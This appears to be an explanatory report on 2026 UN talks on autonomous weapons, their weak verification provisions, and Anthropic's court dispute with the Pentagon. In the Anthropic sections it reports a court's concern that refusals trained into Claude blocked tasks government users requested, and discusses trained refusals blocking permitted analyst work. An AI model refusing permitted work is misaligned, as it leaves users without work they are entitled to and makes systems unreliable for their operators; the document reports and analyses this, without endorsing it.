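The text that the UN experts adopted on 4 September 2026 covers reviews, testing and traceability, but it appears to create no body to check them. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text for the committee that prepared the November conference. He listed a characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. He mentioned no inspectorate, duty to report or procedure for complaints.

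The final report is CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1 is the draft that the chair circulated on 3 September. Delegates kept negotiating until the next evening, so the draft's wording may differ from the final report's. The ICRC's August paper discusses an older draft, from July. Paragraph numbers also changed, with legal reviews moving from paragraph 38 on 3 September to paragraph 37 by the last afternoon.

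The 3 September draft called on states to carry out legal reviews of new systems and of modifications to existing ones. According to an automatic United Nations (2026) transcript of that day's debate, the United States wanted to delete the word "must" and said it could not accept the part on modifications. Russia called a sub-paragraph redundant. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, objected to language taken from the protocol's article 36 and wanted states to conduct reviews only "as appropriate". Brazil considered the paragraph central and suggested a compromise based on an earlier American idea, under which reviews would address substantial changes to the circumstances in which a weapon can be used lawfully.

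The paragraph still contained the word "must" on the last afternoon. Turkey then stated for the record that it reads "must" as referring only to duties each state already has. On that reading, two states could field the same drone and only one would have to review it. Turkey's statement doesn't show what happened to the part on modifications. That part matters a great deal for software that developers retrain every few weeks.

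The July draft required tests in realistic and varied operational environments. On 3 September, Russia proposed a shorter version that called for tests "including within realistic simulations". A state could more easily claim that simulator tests alone satisfy that wording, even though only live trials can show whether the simulator is accurate.

According to the chair, the adopted text specifies how people exercise judgement and control over the weapon. The 3 September draft of this part included the words "as feasible". Sri Lanka warned that these words could turn a legal duty into a matter of preference, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures as options to choose from. Outsiders would find it very hard to dispute a commander's claim that a tighter limit on the weapon was not feasible, because the facts that could refute it are usually secret.

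The 3 September draft kept the requirements that systems be predictable, reliable and traceable but dropped "explainable", which the ICRC had praised in August. Chile and Stop Killer Robots objected. A speaker from Nottingham University pointed out that the draft gave no standard for "adequately reliable", and proposed definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An auditor could check a weapon against that definition. Without a definition, a state could call a weapon traceable even if it stored only a time and a position.

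The chair had also removed a paragraph on the manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of weapons whose use is prohibited. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations (United Nations, 2026, another automatic transcript). Germany said it would raise the subject again in future negotiations. The removal matters for verification because inspectors could check a ban on making and storing a weapon by visiting factories and depots, but they can check a ban on use only by investigating attacks.

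Turkey also said it understood the report as not requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon. Other states with arms industries are likely to take the same view.

### What the November conference decided

The experts' text went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which they meet. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, Anews reports. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international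 'killer robots' pact*.

Many states support a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and at the conference it counted more than 95 that supported a treaty. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed 40 countries that had called for new law by the previous review conference. These counts measure different things, but support has clearly grown. That support did not produce a treaty mandate because the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

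Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Austria had argued in September that another mandate limited to discussion would settle none of the open questions.

The United States opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. At the 2021 conference it had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Its September objections were narrower but consistent with that position, since it wanted the text on reviews to refer only to obligations that states already have.

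Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. Outsiders would then have no common standard for checking compliance. Turkey opposes any step towards a binding instrument and wants a document that only records where states agree.

The ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity, and it still wants binding rules, including a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In August it proposed adding two provisions to the experts' text, one on weapons that target people and one on military objectives by nature, but these would not have created inspectors either. The ICRC wants to settle the rules first, which is reasonable because inspectors can't verify compliance until states agree on what counts as a violation.

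A binding protocol could make outside checks easier even without an inspectorate. The convention's 1996 protocol on landmines requires its parties to submit annual reports, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could require yearly figures on reviews, waivers and suspended weapons. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single country could then block it, but the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons could stay out, as the United States and Russia did with the mine ban.

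### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

A company that supplies software to the armed forces might act as a check by refusing uses it considers unsafe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried this. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, according to the company's court petition, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes the petition.

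Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepts that the armed forces, not companies, make operational decisions, and says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

His claim about reliability is plausible because recognition software has performed badly in unfamiliar places. But press accounts of the dispute cite no trial of Claude in a weapon, and its mistakes in office work or programming don't show how often it would attack the wrong target. The claim also concerns large general-purpose models. An anti-radar munition that follows fixed rules, or a small classifier with frozen weights, needs its own tests and could prove more or less reliable.

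The Pentagon's reply was mainly about who decides. After the department won in court, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". The argument for this is good, since an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. A hidden restriction could also make a system fail in combat. However, a contract that allows all lawful uses leaves the Pentagon's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, and a use can be lawful in principle before anyone has tested whether the software is good enough for it.

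In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. It did so under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the department had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions trained into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. The majority wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign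 sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they didn't matter under the law at issue. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

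On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands unless the court agrees to reconsider it and reaches a different result.

The appeals court ruled on procurement law, and its decision doesn't establish that autonomous weapons are lawful or that Claude would be reliable in one. But the ruling gives a company that wants to keep its Pentagon business a strong reason to accept any lawful use, because a competitor can take the contract of one that refuses. A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak check unless several suppliers hold to the same limit or the buyer has no other supplier.

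### What can a supplier see on a classified network?

Even a supplier whose contract limits how its model may be used may be unable to tell whether the customer respects those limits. Classified networks are separate from the internet, and the armed forces control who can read what passes over them. A company that delivers a model to such a network knows which version it delivered, but it doesn't automatically learn what users ask the model, and most of its staff lack the clearance to look.

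The appeals court's opinion mentions a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. So a supplier and its customer could disagree about both what a restriction means and whether someone has broken it.

Even full logs of a model's use may not show its supplier whether a person checks the model's answers before an attack. Suppose a log records that a user submitted ten pictures of vehicles and asked which was most likely to be a rocket launcher. The user could be an analyst who will check the answer, an instructor preparing an exercise, or a program that passes the answer straight to a drone. The request and the reply would be the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, the supplier would need the drone's mission record, which belongs to the armed forces.

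A refusal trained into the model doesn't require the supplier to observe anything, but the model may refuse to choose a target for an attack and still answer a plain question about which picture shows a launcher. Training it to refuse such questions too would block analysts whose work the contract permits. A refusal that appears only in rare circumstances is also a reliability problem for the customer, whose testers would need to know about it.

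Suppliers are more useful as sources of evidence for an official auditor. The developer of a classifier knows which regions and vehicles were missing from the training pictures, which versions failed its own tests and what changed in each update. Because suppliers have a commercial reason to leave out bad results, their evidence is reliable only if the contract requires disclosure and the auditor can compare the evidence with trial results.

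The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such a law could reveal failures that the department would rather not publicise. But if a drone attacks a tractor and the unit operating it records a destroyed launcher, the supplier has no incident to report.
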